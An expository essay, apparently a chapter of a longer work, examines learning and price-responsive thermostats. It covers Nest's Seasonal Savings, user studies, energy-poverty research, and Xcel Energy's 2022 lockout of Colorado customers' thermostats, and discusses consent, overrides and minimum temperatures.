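Auto-Schedule was meant to keep to the temperatures people had chosen. Seasonal Savings, an optional feature offered at the start of the heating and cooling seasons, deliberately departs from them. Nest Labs' *Seasonal Savings* (2013) reports a trial that the company offered to its beta testers in March 2013. Over two to three weeks, the software lowered the temperatures in each winter schedule in small steps. It made the first and largest cuts at night, then smaller ones in the mornings and evenings, when people were at home and awake. If someone turned the dial, the software took the change into account and sometimes slowed or stopped its own adjustments.

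Of 454 thermostats that qualified, 368 completed the process, and their schedules became 1.5 °F (0.8 °C) cooler on average. Schedules fell by 1.74 °F in households that left the dial alone while the software was making changes, and by 0.97 °F in those that intervened. The average coldest point in the weekly schedule fell from 63.4 °F to 61 °F (about 16 °C). An older person who gets up several times a night is more likely to notice that change than a healthy adult under a duvet.

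The company estimated the energy saved with a linear model, fitted to data from more than 10,000 thermostats:

heating time per day = a × target temperature + b × outdoor temperature + c

Lowering the target by 1 °F reduced heating time by 4.1% on average across the country, so a cut of 1.5 °F saved about 6.2%. Unlike Mozer's formula, this one has no term for discomfort, so a household that turns the heating back up appears in the results only as lost savings. Nest Labs calculated that manual adjustments reduced the potential saving by 24.6%.

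In the company's survey, 80% said they had kept the new schedule, 9% found it less comfortable, and 86% had felt in control throughout. The survey excluded everyone who had dropped out of the trial, and only half of those who completed it replied. Still, these people had agreed to the feature and could stop it from a menu, so for them it was not paternalistic. Their agreement doesn't cover a partner or lodger who knew nothing about it. The software also made its biggest changes while people were asleep and least able to object. That may be considerate, because sleepers under blankets need less heat, but it also makes the absence of objections weaker evidence.

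In the OECD office experiment by Brown and colleagues (2013), workers let a little over a third of the temperature cut stand on average. The Nest households let about three-quarters of theirs stand, 1.5 °F of the 2 °F that the software would have cut if nobody had intervened. The two groups differ in many ways, and the Nest owners had volunteered to save energy. But the size of the change also seems to affect whether people correct it. The smaller cut worked better in the offices, and Seasonal Savings spreads a change of less than one degree Celsius over several weeks. A designer who wanted to avoid complaints would also make small, gradual changes, whether or not the residents were warm enough.

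### Why the dial turned

Yang and Newman interviewed 23 people from 19 households in 2012, and in ten of those households the main user also kept a diary for three weeks. Most participants liked the thermostat. One woman had found her old one so confusing that she wore a sweatshirt indoors in summer rather than touch it, but now she adjusted the temperature from her phone. Participants were less happy with the features meant to be intelligent. Nine, many of whom had regular routines, said the thermostat remembered their settings well enough, while eight said the learning did not work well.

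One of the eight participants had his pregnant daughter to stay. She disliked the heat, so the family turned the temperature down, and the thermostat began to repeat the change as though they would want it every day. "It makes assumptions, and I don't like the assumptions", he told the researchers. He had been pleased with the thermostat six months earlier, but now he was thinking of removing it. Another participant had the opposite complaint and called the thermostat "arrogant" because it would not stay at 75 °F for the evening. Both problems arose because turning the dial shows which temperature someone wants but not for how long, so the father could not limit the change to his daughter's visit.

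The users, in turn, could not tell how many adjustments the thermostat needed before it changed the schedule, or whether it had finished learning. One wrote in his diary that the instructions "basically ask for trust, (perhaps before trust is earned)". Another was working at home in hot weather when Auto-Away let the temperature rise to about 80 °F (27 °C). He switched the feature off, but was so unsure this had worked that he walked past the sensor once an hour for the next six hours. He left Auto-Away off even after finding, a week later, that the air conditioning had run all day in an empty house.

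People worked around these faults. One man erased a schedule that was "all over the map" and then limited himself to three adjustments a day, so that the software had less to misinterpret. Others regularly checked the learned schedule and deleted what they did not want. One father programmed his thermostat by hand because he did not want it to learn from the rest of the family. All this took considerable effort, which the device was supposed to spare them. When the thermostat stopped learning after one participant deleted some settings, he supposed that it was "probably my fault".

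The participants were mostly affluent people with technical jobs, and 18 of the 19 main users were men. The study can't show how common the problems were among owners in general, but it does show that expertise didn't prevent them. Yang and Newman found that other members of the household often used the Nest as they had used the old thermostat. This may have spared them some frustration, but the software still learned from what they did.

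### Three repairs

More sensors would have helped, and Yang and Newman list several things the Nest could have measured but did not, including humidity and which household members were home. They argue that a gap would remain however many sensors a designer added, because some events, such as a fever, are too rare to form a pattern. They propose three design directions instead.

*Exception flagging* would let people mark an adjustment that the software should not learn from. The father could have lowered the temperature for his daughter and flagged the change as temporary. Yang and Newman think this would be easy to program but hard to design well, since people do not always know at the time that a change is an exception, and nobody has worked out when to ask them afterwards. The choice of default matters more than the flag itself. If the software learns from every change people don't flag,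 a guest or a confused resident will alter the schedule by accident. Learning only from confirmed changes would be slower, but it would make the software's mistakes easier to trace.

*Incidental intelligibility* means explaining software in small pieces while people use it for something else. Few users will read about how a thermostat learns, but someone who has just turned the dial might read a one-line notice that the thermostat will repeat the change next Tuesday. Of the three proposals, this one does the most to meet Van Kleek and colleagues' demand for understanding as well as control. The father would also have learned what was happening while his daughter was still there.

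*Constrained engagement* is a design approach for software that needs occasional thoughtful input from people. Designers should keep those demands small, since a home may eventually hold dozens of such devices. Yang and Newman thought the Nest mostly did this well. Its energy history got people interested, and the savings the researchers observed came from users' own efforts rather than the automation. One man saw that his air conditioner was running for ten or more hours a day, raised the setting by a degree, and cut the running time to six or seven hours.

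That kind of interest does not last. Yang, Newman and Forlizzi, in *Making Sustainability Sustainable* (2014), returned to nine of the households after 12 to 21 months of use and found that people interacted with the thermostat less than before and were missing chances to save energy. A design that depends on attentive owners may therefore work best in the months when researchers and reviewers are looking at it. Flags have the same weakness because someone has to remember to use them, which a person with a fever is unlikely to do.

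### Suggesting a schedule instead of imposing one

A system can also show its uncertain guesses to the household before acting on them. ThermoCoach, a research system tested in the summer of 2014, did this by email. For six weeks it used motion sensors and Bluetooth tags to estimate when each home was occupied. It then sent each household its current schedule and three alternatives, called High Comfort, Energy Saver and Super Energy Saver. Each alternative came with a predicted saving (5%, 7% or 10%) and a plain statement about comfort, from "Barely change" to "Will decrease". People could activate a schedule with one click, edit it first, or ignore the email and keep their current schedule.

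*How Does Eco-Coaching Help to Save Energy?* (Yang, Pisharoty and colleagues, 2016) covers 36 households with Nest thermostats, divided into three groups. One group programmed the thermostats by hand, one used the automatic features, and one received suggestions from ThermoCoach. The ThermoCoach group saved 4.7% more energy than the manual group and 12.4% more than the automatic group, which saved the least. These percentages are rough because each group had only about a dozen homes. The choices people made are clearer evidence. Eight of the 13 ThermoCoach homes adopted a new schedule. Six of those eight had previously kept one temperature around the clock, whereas none of the nine such homes in the other groups changed theirs.

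The interviews show that the choice let people act on information the software lacked, before anyone was uncomfortable and without having to explain themselves to it. One woman picked High Comfort because her husband was at home all summer with an injury. Another household refused a warmer night because the woman interviewed was already having hot flashes. Families with rabbits or fish rejected or edited schedules that would have overheated the animals, which the occupancy sensors were not set up to detect.

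Leaving the decision to the household does not make a suggestion neutral. All three alternatives used less cooling than the current schedule. Even the mildest, called High Comfort, gave one man a setting 8 °F warmer than usual for part of the day. The name describes the schedule relative to the other two suggestions, not to the one he already had, so "smallest change" would be more honest. Some recipients of the emails found this range reassuring, and one said that having options made the family feel in charge.

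Consent at the start was also not enough. A woman who had accepted a schedule kept finding the thermostat at 83 °F (28 °C) and turning it down, not realising that the schedule had set it. ThermoCoach did nothing with these corrections. She suggested that it should have written to tell her she was consistently overriding the recommendation, and offered her another. In Tronto's terms, the researchers had built a good way to propose care but had not built a way to find out how people received it.

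### Do smart thermostats save energy?

Manufacturers and utilities usually justify these devices by the energy they save. The largest randomised test described here involved customers of Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), a Californian utility, and used a Honeywell thermostat, not the Nest. People could program it and control it by phone, and it compared their settings with those of similar households, but it did not build a schedule from dial turns. In *The Human Perils of Scaling Smart Technologies*, Brandon, Clapp and colleagues (2022) analysed two experiments with 1,385 volunteer households. Some were randomly chosen to be offered free installation, and about 73% of those had the thermostat installed. In the paper's 2024 revision, the device lowered electricity use by 0.09% and raised gas use by 1.70% over 18 months, but neither figure differs reliably from zero.

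Going by the paper's standard errors, the true effect on electricity could be anywhere between a saving and an increase of nearly 4%, so the experiment cannot rule out the 1.3% saving that engineers predicted for these homes. The gas estimate is stronger evidence against the engineers' predictions, because it rules out the 4% saving they expected.

Brandon and colleagues looked for the reason in the thermostats' records. Nearly everyone had programmed a schedule, most of them on the day of installation, and the typical settings followed official advice on saving energy. But people overrode the schedule about 1.7 times a day, usually to get more heating in winter and more cooling in summer. Engineers had built their models on the assumption that people would leave the schedule alone. Brandon and colleagues compare this to patients not taking their prescribed medicine.

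A prescription is meant to benefit the patient, whereas the residents mostly set their own thermostat schedules, and the goal they failed to "comply" with was an energy saving that somebody else had forecast. Brandon and colleagues say that a wish for a more comfortable home explains much of the behaviour. A household that stays warmer for the same money has gained something, though the gain will not show up in a study that measures only kilowatt-hours and therms. The finding is still a serious problem for public subsidies that promise savings, but it is much weaker evidence that the residents were using their thermostats badly.

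A 2026 study in *Management Science* by Saed Alizamir, Michael Blair and Shouqiang Wang found that automation and manual control can each increase energy use. It used records donated for research by thousands of owners of ecobee thermostats, a rival brand. *Your Thermostat Could Be Costing You More Than You Think* (UVA Research News, 2026) explains that owners who left the thermostat in automatic mode, which switches between heating and cooling as needed but does not learn, used more energy in spring and autumn, when people who chose the mode by hand tended to turn the system off. Over shorter periods, people who overrode a schedule with "hold" often forgot to cancel it and used more energy than those who left the schedule running. The owners chose these settings themselves, so some of the difference may reflect differences between the people who chose them.

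The researchers suggest that manufacturers could remind people about a long hold or have it expire automatically. Soft paternalism allows only the reminder, which is a way to check whether the hold was a mistake. With automatic expiry, manufacturers would be assuming that it was, so someone who set a hold at 21 °C because of bronchitis, and meant it to last, would find the room cooling again without having been asked.

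### What an override reveals

Engineers have treated overrides as training data, and economists have treated them as non-compliance. Korus-Du, Stevens and colleagues (2026) argue in *Heating in human-HVAC interaction for smart homes*, an overview of 541 studies, that an override can have several different causes. The software may have predicted badly, or the person may want some say. The change may also be a compromise between members of the household, an act of care for someone vulnerable, or a response to a schedule the household cannot afford. They write that calling overrides inefficient without knowing the circumstances throws away the information needed to work out what went wrong.

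An override shows only that somebody operated a control, not that they were uncomfortable. One of Yang and Newman's participants spent his first week with the Nest adjusting it constantly "because it was fun to do". The PG&E records also could not show how many people in a home used the app, or which of them had made a change. Someone who turns up the heat may still be following a plan to save. A few PG&E households set the schedule to about 55 °F (13 °C) every morning, which in effect switched the heating off, and turned it up by hand whenever they got home. In the data, each of these increases looks like a large, wasteful override, but it was part of a thrifty routine for people who came home at different times.

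A single turn of the dial at nine in the evening could mean almost anything, but ten in two weeks suggest that the schedule is wrong for somebody, as it was for the woman who kept finding 83 °F. The right response depends on why she keeps turning the dial. If she wants the change every evening, the thermostat should learn it, but if she is making up for a draught or a badly placed sensor, a new schedule may only hide the problem. Asking her a short question would be more useful than making another guess.

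A designer can learn even less from the absence of overrides. In *Smart Thermostats, Automation, and Time-Varying Prices*, Blonz, Palmer and colleagues (2025) studied a feature that let homes grow warmer on summer afternoons when electricity was expensive, and found that customers seldom overrode it even when they were uncomfortable. People may also not notice that the temperature is wrong. In one of the diaries that Yang, Newman and Forlizzi collected from owners of ordinary thermostats, a woman forgot to turn the heating up from 64 °F to her usual 70 °F, and realized it only after her husband came home and remarked on the cold two days in a row. This apparently did her no harm, but some older people can be harmed by cold before they feel it, so the absence of overrides doesn't show that they are safe.

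Low energy use can be misread in the same way. Korus-Du and colleagues warn that researchers may record harmful underheating as successful conservation unless they also look at indoor temperatures and at what a household can afford. A thermostat already measures the temperature of at least one room, so it could check with the occupants when a home is cold and nobody has turned up the heat. A program built to learn preferences would count the same home as a success.

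### When the software fails and when support ends

A thermostat that learns what someone wants is of little use if it does not turn the heating on. In December 2015 Nest sent out a software update with a fault that drained the batteries of some thermostats and shut them down in January, leaving homes cold. Matt Rogers, one of the company's founders, told *The New York Times* that the fault had taken about two weeks to appear. Some owners had to take the thermostat off the wall, charge it with a USB cable and restart it.

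Tronto's point that competence is a moral matter applies here. The owners had done nothing wrong, and most had no reason to know that the software had changed. Because the company could alter a thermostat in someone's home overnight, it was responsible for what happened next. Yet whoever was in the house had to make the repair. A healthy owner could do it with some annoyance, but a person with poor sight or shaky hands might have sat in the cold until a visitor came. A simple backup circuit that kept the home above a minimum temperature whenever the software stopped would have protected that person better than any improvement in the thermostat's learning.

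Responsibility can also end on a date the company chooses. On 25 October 2025 Google, which had bought Nest in 2014, ended online support for the first two generations of the thermostat, the first of which dated from 2011. These thermostats still control the heating and let people change the temperature and schedule on the device, but they no longer receive software updates or connect to the phone app. Google gave six months' notice and offered discounts on a newer model.

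Fourteen years is a long time for consumer electronics to last, but people expect a thermostat to last as long as the boiler. Little has changed for residents who use the dial. The loss of app control affects households where someone else adjusted the heating, such as a daughter who turned it up from another town because her father could no longer read the display. The notice would have gone to her, as the account holder. If she missed it, her father still has a working thermostat, but nobody can adjust it for him remotely.

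## Heating agents that trade warmth against a changing price

A learning thermostat like the Nest has to estimate what temperature people want. Where the price of energy changes through the day, a controller also has to estimate how much warmth a household would give up to save a given sum. Suppliers have a reason to vary prices because wind and solar output changes with the weather. Under real-time pricing, the price may change every half-hour, and few people want to check it 48 times a day. Software can easily track the price, but it needs a value for warmth. Mozer's heating controller based that value on hourly pay. Researchers at the universities of Southampton and Zurich tried to get it from the residents.

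*It is Too Hot* (Alan, Shann and colleagues, 2016) describes a trial in 30 British homes over four weeks in February and March 2015. The price moved between 5p and 35p, following wholesale prices from the previous year with the extremes removed. Each household started with an online budget of £100. Each day the researchers deducted the cost of running the boiler, and at the end they paid the household whatever remained, so heating the home for an evening at 35p reduced the final payment.

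### Three ways to put a value on warmth

The *manual* thermostat had four sliders, which set the temperature for four price levels. The sliders had to form a straight line, so moving one also moved others. As people adjusted them, the screen updated an estimate of the cost over 30 days.

The *direct learning* thermostat had plus and minus buttons. The software treated each press as evidence of what the person wanted at the current price, revised its estimate, and heated the house to the temperature the estimate implied. Because it allowed for error in each press, someone might have to press several times to move the setting by half a degree. A second page showed the learned sliders and a table of the person's past choices with the price at the time.

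The *indirect learning* thermostat used the same algorithm but first gave people the temperature they had asked for. After an hour, which it counted down on the screen, it returned to the temperature it had learned for the price at that time.

All three had a boost button that ran the heating for an hour. The software didn't learn from these presses, so the button worked as a simple version of the exception flag that Yang and Newman had proposed for the Nest.

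Alan (2016), in *People’s Interaction with Future Autonomous Energy Systems in Their Everyday Lives*, a doctoral thesis, gives the formula behind the two learning designs, which comes from earlier work by Mike Shann and Sven Seuken. In slightly simpler notation, the benefit of keeping a house at temperature T for an hour is:

benefit = a − b(T\* − T)² − L × p × (T − outdoor temperature)

T\* is the temperature the person likes best, and a is what they would pay for an hour of it. The number b, in pence, sets how fast the discomfort cost grows as the house moves away from T\*. L is the energy needed each hour to keep the house one degree warmer, and p is the price of that energy. The benefit is greatest when:

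T = T\* − (L × p) / 2b

The target therefore falls in a straight line as the price rises, and the formula sets no lower limit. It falls faster in a draughty house, where L is large, so two people with the same tastes will get different temperatures if one has worse insulation.

### A month of changing prices

Most households chose lower temperatures at higher prices, while two kept the same temperature whatever the price. Some people responded in ways that the learning software was not built to record. A teacher began heating the house at six, when energy was cheaper, instead of at a quarter to seven. Others put on a jumper, fetched a blanket or lit a wood-burning stove. One woman enjoyed seeing the price drop to 5p and pressed boost for extra heat.

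People generally learned by trial and error how much cold they could accept. One woman with a manual thermostat found her house "freezing cold" and thought the heating had broken, then saw that the price was 35p and raised her lowest setting. No algorithm had guessed wrongly, since she had a slider for that price, but she only learned what its setting meant by being cold. A healthy adult can tolerate learning this way, but it is a bad way to learn for somebody who is slow to notice cold. The paper's title comes from a woman with the opposite problem, whose direct learning thermostat had overheated the house. The software considered only the price and her past choices, and she thought it had inferred that she liked the house warm at that price.

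In interviews with 26 of the households, everyone was happy for the thermostat to respond to prices on their behalf, and most felt in control. One man said this depended on being able to override it easily. The teacher who had moved her heating to six o'clock wanted the thermostat to "let me decide more and not decide for me all the time".

Alan and colleagues found no significant differences between the three groups in how people used the thermostats or how much they saved, which is unsurprising with about ten varied homes in each group. However, the groups differed in how well they understood the software. Several people with the indirect version thought it was learning what times of day they wanted heat. An antiques dealer with the direct version explained the link with price correctly, while two computer science doctoral students with the indirect version did not. The direct version was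 more awkward to use, but it showed people immediately how the software had interpreted each press.

A separate trial in Alan's thesis gives better evidence about blame. A program called Tariff Agent helped 12 households choose the cheapest electricity tariff each day for six weeks. It assumed that people would use as much electricity each day as they had the day before, unless they told it otherwise, and its predictions identified the best tariff 65% of the time. Four households let it switch tariffs and text them afterwards, and nobody let it switch without telling them. When asked about its mistakes, participants mostly blamed themselves. "I think it was always my fault", one said. Alan finds this promising because people who feel responsible may keep using an imperfect system. But the researchers had chosen the crude forecasting rule, and a household that blames itself for a high bill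 is unlikely to complain to whoever could improve the software.

### Two households, one price rise

Suppose two households like their homes at 21 °C and feel the cold equally. Each house needs 0.2 kilowatt-hours an hour for every degree of warmth, and at five o'clock the price per kilowatt-hour rises from 5p to 35p. The first household can afford the higher price and turns the heating down only a little when energy is expensive. The second has £12 to last until Friday and turns it down a lot. The software learns a value of b for each household from these choices.

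| Household | Learned b | Target at 5p | Target at 35p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can absorb the cost | 2p | 20.75 °C | 19.25 °C |
| Cannot absorb the cost | 0.5p | 20 °C | 14 °C |

The formula's measure of discomfort rises with the square of the temperature difference, so it is sixteen times as large for the second household as for the first when the price is high.

Alan's thesis calls b a person's "sensitivity" to departures from the preferred temperature, but b is an amount of money, so it depends on both how unpleasant they find a degree of cold and how much a penny matters to them. If the two households mind the cold equally but a penny matters four times as much to the second, its b will be a quarter of the first's. A rich household that minded the cold a quarter as much would produce exactly the same record. More dial turns would not help to tell them apart, because every turn reflects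 both.

Meter data suggest that many households are in the second position. Cong, Nock and colleagues (2022), in *Unveiling hidden energy poverty using the energy equity gap*, estimated the outdoor temperature at which 4,577 households began to use air conditioning. Low-income households began at temperatures 2.6 to 4.2 °C higher than high-income households did. Huang, Cong and colleagues (2023), in *Inequalities across cooling and heating in households*, found a 3.3 °C gap for electric heating in northern Illinois, using data from more than 22,000 homes. Some of that difference could come from the buildings, since a small flat next to heated ones stays warm for longer. The usual measure of energy poverty, the share of income spent on energy, misses people who go without. Iowa Environmental Council's *Who has been hidden in energy poverty?* gives the example of a woman who spends very little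 of her income on energy because she cannot use her air conditioner.

This makes it hard to accept Alan's claim, in the University of Southampton's press release about the trial, *Smart thermostat puts energy money saving at household fingertips* (2016), that people are "ready" to accept a home four degrees colder if it saves them money. The participants were volunteers, most of them better educated than average, and they were trying to keep more of a £100 reward from the researchers. A family that lets its home cool by four degrees so that it can buy food is not "ready" in the same sense.

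*AdaHeat* (Panagopoulos, Alam and colleagues, 2015) presents a heating controller that minimises w × discomfort + (1 − w) × cost, where w is a weight between 0 and 1. The resident gives simple feedback, and the controller changes w in fixed steps until they are satisfied. The paper criticises Mozer's fixed conversion of discomfort into dollars because the right rate differs between people and changes over time, for reasons such as "availability of money" and "health conditions". The controller can follow such changes, but it records them all only as changes in w. If someone lowers w because they have lost their job, the controller will let the house get colder, just as it would for someone who had bought a thicker duvet.

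### What a minimum temperature can and cannot do

AdaHeat has no minimum temperature either. Panagopoulos and colleagues left out such hard limits, which ensured that the controller could always find a feasible plan. If a boiler cannot get a house up to 18 °C by seven on a freezing morning, a program that must never allow less than 18 has no plan to follow. Designers can avoid this by adding a very large penalty for each degree below the minimum, so that the controller gets as close as it can. AdaHeat ran only in simulation, with data from one living room in Cambridge.

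The minimum temperature should apply to the software but not to the resident. If the controller can't choose a temperature below 18 °C but the resident can still turn the dial down to 16 °C, the safeguard isn't paternalistic, because it doesn't interfere with the resident's choice. It also protects people who never touch the controls. In the example, it would keep the second household at 18 °C instead of 14 °C when energy costs 35p.

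Those four degrees would cost 28p an hour, or about £34 a month if the high price lasted four hours every evening. A household with £12 until Friday may not have that. If so, a minimum temperature alone would keep the home warm but put the household in debt, so a carefully designed system would also try to find out why the learned target was so low. It could tell the resident that their settings would let the house fall to 14 °C at peak prices, and ask whether they like it that cool or are trying to save money, since the dial settings don't show which. Some people will be too embarrassed to answer, or won't want their energy supplier to know, so the question should be optional and the answer private unless the resident agrees to share it.

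If the answer is money, the system could offer to put the resident in touch with someone who can help with bills, benefits or insulation. Insulation deals with part of the cause, since halving the heat loss of the second house would raise its target at 35p from 14 °C to 17.5 °C with no change in what the household was willing to pay. The energy researcher Destenie Nock, who worked on both of the meter studies, describes cutbacks by low-income households as "hidden poverty" and argues that smart meters could help find it on a large scale. In Tronto's terms, detecting the pattern is only the first phase of care. Somebody still has to take responsibility for responding, because a referral that nobody answers won't make the house warmer.

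### California: prices, notifications and a forgotten setting

*Beyond Automation* (Bourg, Godinez and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of price-responsive thermostats in 63 Californian homes, 41 of which the project classed as low-income or burdened by air pollution. The tests used two brands of thermostat and ran in seven periods between February 2023 and July 2025. Software collected the next day's hourly prices, picked the two to four most expensive hours, and changed the thermostat setting by 1 to 4 °F during them. Six of the periods tested reduced cooling, and one, in winter, tested heating. On many days the software also cooled the house in advance. Residents could override any change, though one brand would have let the researchers prevent this.

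Cooling a house in advance seems to have made the later warmth harder to bear in these homes, although it is meant to make it easier. Slightly more people opted out on days with precooling, and participants told interviewers that they felt the heat more afterwards. People who opted out tended to set the thermostat about a degree cooler than it had been before the change.

In spring 2025 the researchers tried to follow prices more closely by sending a new instruction every hour, which in theory saved more money. Residents could get up to seven notifications in one control period, and they lost patience. No thermostat completed all the changes on any test day.

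Sanguinetti, Alston-Stepnitz and colleagues (2024), in *Load Flexibility*, interviewed a few of the households with the first brand. Its app had a savings setting from 1 to 5, which controlled how far the temperature could move, and the instructions asked participants to choose at least 3. Nobody interviewed could remember their setting or clearly understood what it did. One person who had often overridden the thermostat said they would have chosen a lower number if they had known what the setting did. This setting was the project's version of b, but the people interviewed didn't know they could use it to say how much discomfort a saving was worth. Another participant left the system off except when they needed it, thinking this would save the most money. The software could therefore do nothing in that home, although the participant may have cared more than most about the bill.

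Bourg and colleagues found no significant difference between low-income and other areas in how often thermostats of the second brand followed instructions. They had too few homes with the first brand to make the same comparison. The result is mildly reassuring, but it shows only whether people let the changes happen. The prices were also test prices that did not appear on anyone's bill, so the project could not show what a family does when cooling becomes expensive on a hot afternoon.

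### Small savings and who pays for them

The best argument for these systems is that they save money with almost no effort, which seems to be true for many households. In the randomised trial of 2,133 thermostats in Ontario, Blonz and colleagues found that automation cut the running time of air conditioners by about 44 minutes during the six most expensive hours of the day. That saved each household 22 to 29 Canadian cents a day. About two-thirds of the households had no extra discomfort, mainly because they were usually out. Across 100,000 homes, the automation would cut demand by 8 to 11 megawatts on an average summer afternoon, about a quarter of the capacity of a small power plant built for peak demand.

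The discomfort fell mainly on people who were usually at home during the day, many of whom were probably retired, ill or looking after small children. It averaged only about a quarter of a degree Fahrenheit. But these people were giving up comfort for perhaps eight dollars a month, and the feature's default strength was 4 out of 5. Blonz and colleagues conclude from the low number of overrides that customers were willing to make this trade. Some surely were, but the Californian interviews make it hard to assume that they all knew they were making it. A gentler default for homes occupied all day would lose little of the saving, since most homes in the trial were empty during the day.

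Savings in California varied widely. Among thermostats of the second brand that completed the changes, the calculated daily electricity cost fell by 15% in summer 2024 but only about 2% in summer 2025. In the winter test, heating the homes that completed the changes cost about half what the researchers would otherwise have expected. These figures exclude everyone who opted out.

Heat storage could avoid much of the conflict between warmth and price. A heat pump, which uses electricity to draw heat from the outside air, can fill a hot-water tank while electricity is cheap and warm the house from the tank later. Sanguinetti and colleagues interviewed two households with such a system, which stores up to 7 kilowatt-hours and can shift its electricity use twice a day. One resident thought the house had been slower to warm up in the mornings, but the company's data showed no delay. Neither household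 could override the shifts. One of the two residents, who was 84, did not want an app, so a design that relied on an app for consent would not have suited them.

In a third home, the heat pump heated water in a tank beside a wall that vibrated, and the noise would have disturbed the resident's sleep. The resident, an energy professional and a colleague of the research team, told the researchers not to run it at night and set the range within which they could vary the indoor temperature. The researchers agreed to both limits before the tests began.

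## Colorado's locked thermostats: when the utility refuses the override

The residents in the Californian tests could override any change they disliked, but on Tuesday 30 August 2022, about 22,000 households in Colorado could not turn their thermostats down for hours. Xcel Energy, an electricity company with 1.5 million customers in the state, was holding them at a higher setting to save power. The households belonged to AC Rewards, a demand response programme. In such programmes, a utility pays customers to let it cut or shift their electricity use at peak times.

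### An afternoon at 79 degrees

It was about 90 °F (32 °C) outside when Tony Talarico tried to cool his partner's home in Arvada, near Denver. The thermostat displayed a message that the temperature was locked because of an "energy emergency". He could normally override such messages, but this time the setting stayed at 78 or 79 °F (about 26 °C), according to Denver7's *Thousands of Xcel customers locked out of thermostats during 'energy emergency'*. Dozens of other customers complained on social media, and some reported indoor temperatures as high as 88 °F (31 °C).

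Those highest readings are puzzling, because a thermostat set to 79 °F should start the air conditioner whenever the house is warmer than that. Some of the air conditioners may have been too weak for the weather, or Xcel may have been changing the setting and also switching them off and on. Capping the thermostat setting therefore does not guarantee that the room will stay below a given temperature.

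Xcel blamed the lockout on hot weather, heavy air conditioning use and an unexpected outage in Pueblo. 9NEWS's *Xcel took over thermostats of thousands of customers for the first time* adds that a unit at a power plant had gone offline, and that the company denied selling electricity out of state. Xcel had never locked the thermostats before in the programme's six years. The programme had 22,190 participants in Colorado, about 1.5% of the company's customers there. Each received a $100 credit for joining and $25 for every year they took part.

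Emmett Romine, a vice president at Xcel, told Denver7 that these customers had chosen to join and had agreed to give up some control. He described the result as "a bit uncomfortable for a short period of time" and very helpful to everyone. Talarico replied that he had no idea he could lose control of the thermostat, and that he thought an emergency meant a danger to life, such as a massive wildfire.

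In a follow-up report, two customers complained to Denver7 about enrolment and notice. Thomas Nunley said his thermostat had locked without warning, although he had never signed up or received any reward. When he called Xcel, no supervisor was available, and more than a week later nobody had called him back. Xcel responded only with a general statement that customers join these programmes voluntarily. When Lisa Bledsoe's home in Greeley reached 80 °F, she assumed her air conditioner was broken and paid $99 for a visit from a technician, who found nothing wrong. She was not in AC Rewards, but ten years earlier she had joined Saver's Switch, an older Xcel programme that turns air conditioners off and on remotely.

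### The emergency clause

According to 9NEWS, Xcel had disclosed on its website that customers could opt out of an event at any time, but that on rare occasions a system emergency could trigger one they could not override.

Xcel Energy's terms for Minnesota, which it filed with South Dakota's regulator in 2019, give a more detailed version of the rule, though Colorado's terms may have differed. Customers could leave a "voluntary event" at any time, and Xcel had never called more than ten of these in a summer. It could call a "mandatory event" only after a Level 2 alert, as defined by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which sets standards for the grid. Such an alert means a supplier can no longer provide all the electricity its customers are expected to need. Under these terms, Xcel could not lock thermostats just because electricity was expensive.

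Xcel could also change the terms at any time, while customers had to stay for at least 12 months. In South Dakota, according to Xcel Energy's *Data Request No. 1-24* (2019), anyone who left sooner would lose the $75 credit for joining. The company could remove people who opted out of voluntary events too often. When South Dakota's regulator asked why Xcel should pay customers who could opt out, the company answered that it would track opt-outs and might remove customers who abused them.

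The Minnesota terms also affected people who had not signed them. Customers agreed to make a reasonable attempt to restrict other people's access to the thermostat, including the rest of their household. Xcel presumably wanted to prevent tampering. When Xcel supplied and installed a thermostat for free, it still owned the device for two years. Spiekermann and Pallas give the "right for the last word" to a machine's owner, so in those homes it would have belonged to Xcel. The terms contain no exemption for illness, age or disability.

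### What happens during an event

Utilities run these programmes because electricity supply has to match demand at all times. *Electricity Demand Response* (O'Connor, 2026), a briefing for Colorado's legislature, explains that excess demand can damage equipment and cause long blackouts. Utilities usually run their cheapest power plants first and keep expensive "peaking" plants idle for most of the year, until demand is highest. If supply still falls short, a utility can order rolling blackouts, briefly cutting off one area after another to prevent a larger failure. With demand response, it can instead have thousands of homes each use a little less. A 2025 assessment that O'Connor cites found that such programmes could meet about 6.5% of peak demand in the organised wholesale markets.

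Thermostats often *pre-cool* a house before an event, while electricity is still plentiful. If a resident keeps the house at 75 °F, for example, the thermostat might lower the setting to 73 °F so that the house is cooler than usual when the event starts.

The *setback* comes next. At three o'clock the thermostat raises the setting to 79 °F, four degrees above the resident's choice. Four degrees is the largest change Google describes for Nest thermostats in Xcel's programme. The air conditioner stays off while the house warms, then runs just enough to hold 79 °F.

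At the *release*, the thermostat returns to 75 °F and the air conditioner runs hard to cool the house back down. If every home did this at once, demand could peak again, so the utility may release homes in groups.

The air conditioner can stay off for two hours before the house reaches 79 °F, or three hours with pre-cooling, if the house warms by 2 °F an hour. At 4 °F an hour, both times are halved. The grid needs the saving most on very hot days, when each home can provide it for less time before becoming uncomfortable.

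Xcel's Minnesota terms also allow it to cycle the air conditioner, for example by turning the compressor off for 15 minutes and then on for 15. Cycling doesn't limit how hot the home can get, because half the usual running time may not be enough to keep up with the heat.

O'Connor notes that federal law requires demand response to be a quantifiable and reliable resource. The engineering argument for a lock is that an operator who expects 20 megawatts from thermostats during an emergency will be short of power if people cancel as soon as their homes get hot.

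### What refusing overrides gains

How much a lock adds depends on how many people would otherwise override. *A data-driven study of thermostat overrides during demand response events* (2021) covers 6,389 connected thermostats in North America in the summer of 2019. The average event began at about 3 p.m. and lasted three hours. The overall override rate was 12.9%, and about the same share of the expected power reduction was lost to overrides. In a decision tree analysis, which repeatedly splits records into groups with different outcomes, the override rate depended especially on how often people normally changed the temperature, how hot it was outside, how long the event lasted and people's experience of earlier events.

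Suppose 22,000 homes each cut their demand by an average of one kilowatt, for a total of 22 megawatts. If overrides reduce that by 12.9%, the utility still gets about 19 megawatts, so refusing them adds only about 3. But emergencies tend to come on very hot days, when more people may want to override. Méndez, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Who Programs Their Thermostat and How?*, cite earlier research in which overrides wiped out nearly half of the potential reductions from similar programmes. At that rate, a lock would add about 11 megawatts, which makes a much better case for it. Neither figure measures how many people would override if a message told them a blackout was likely and asked them to wait until seven.

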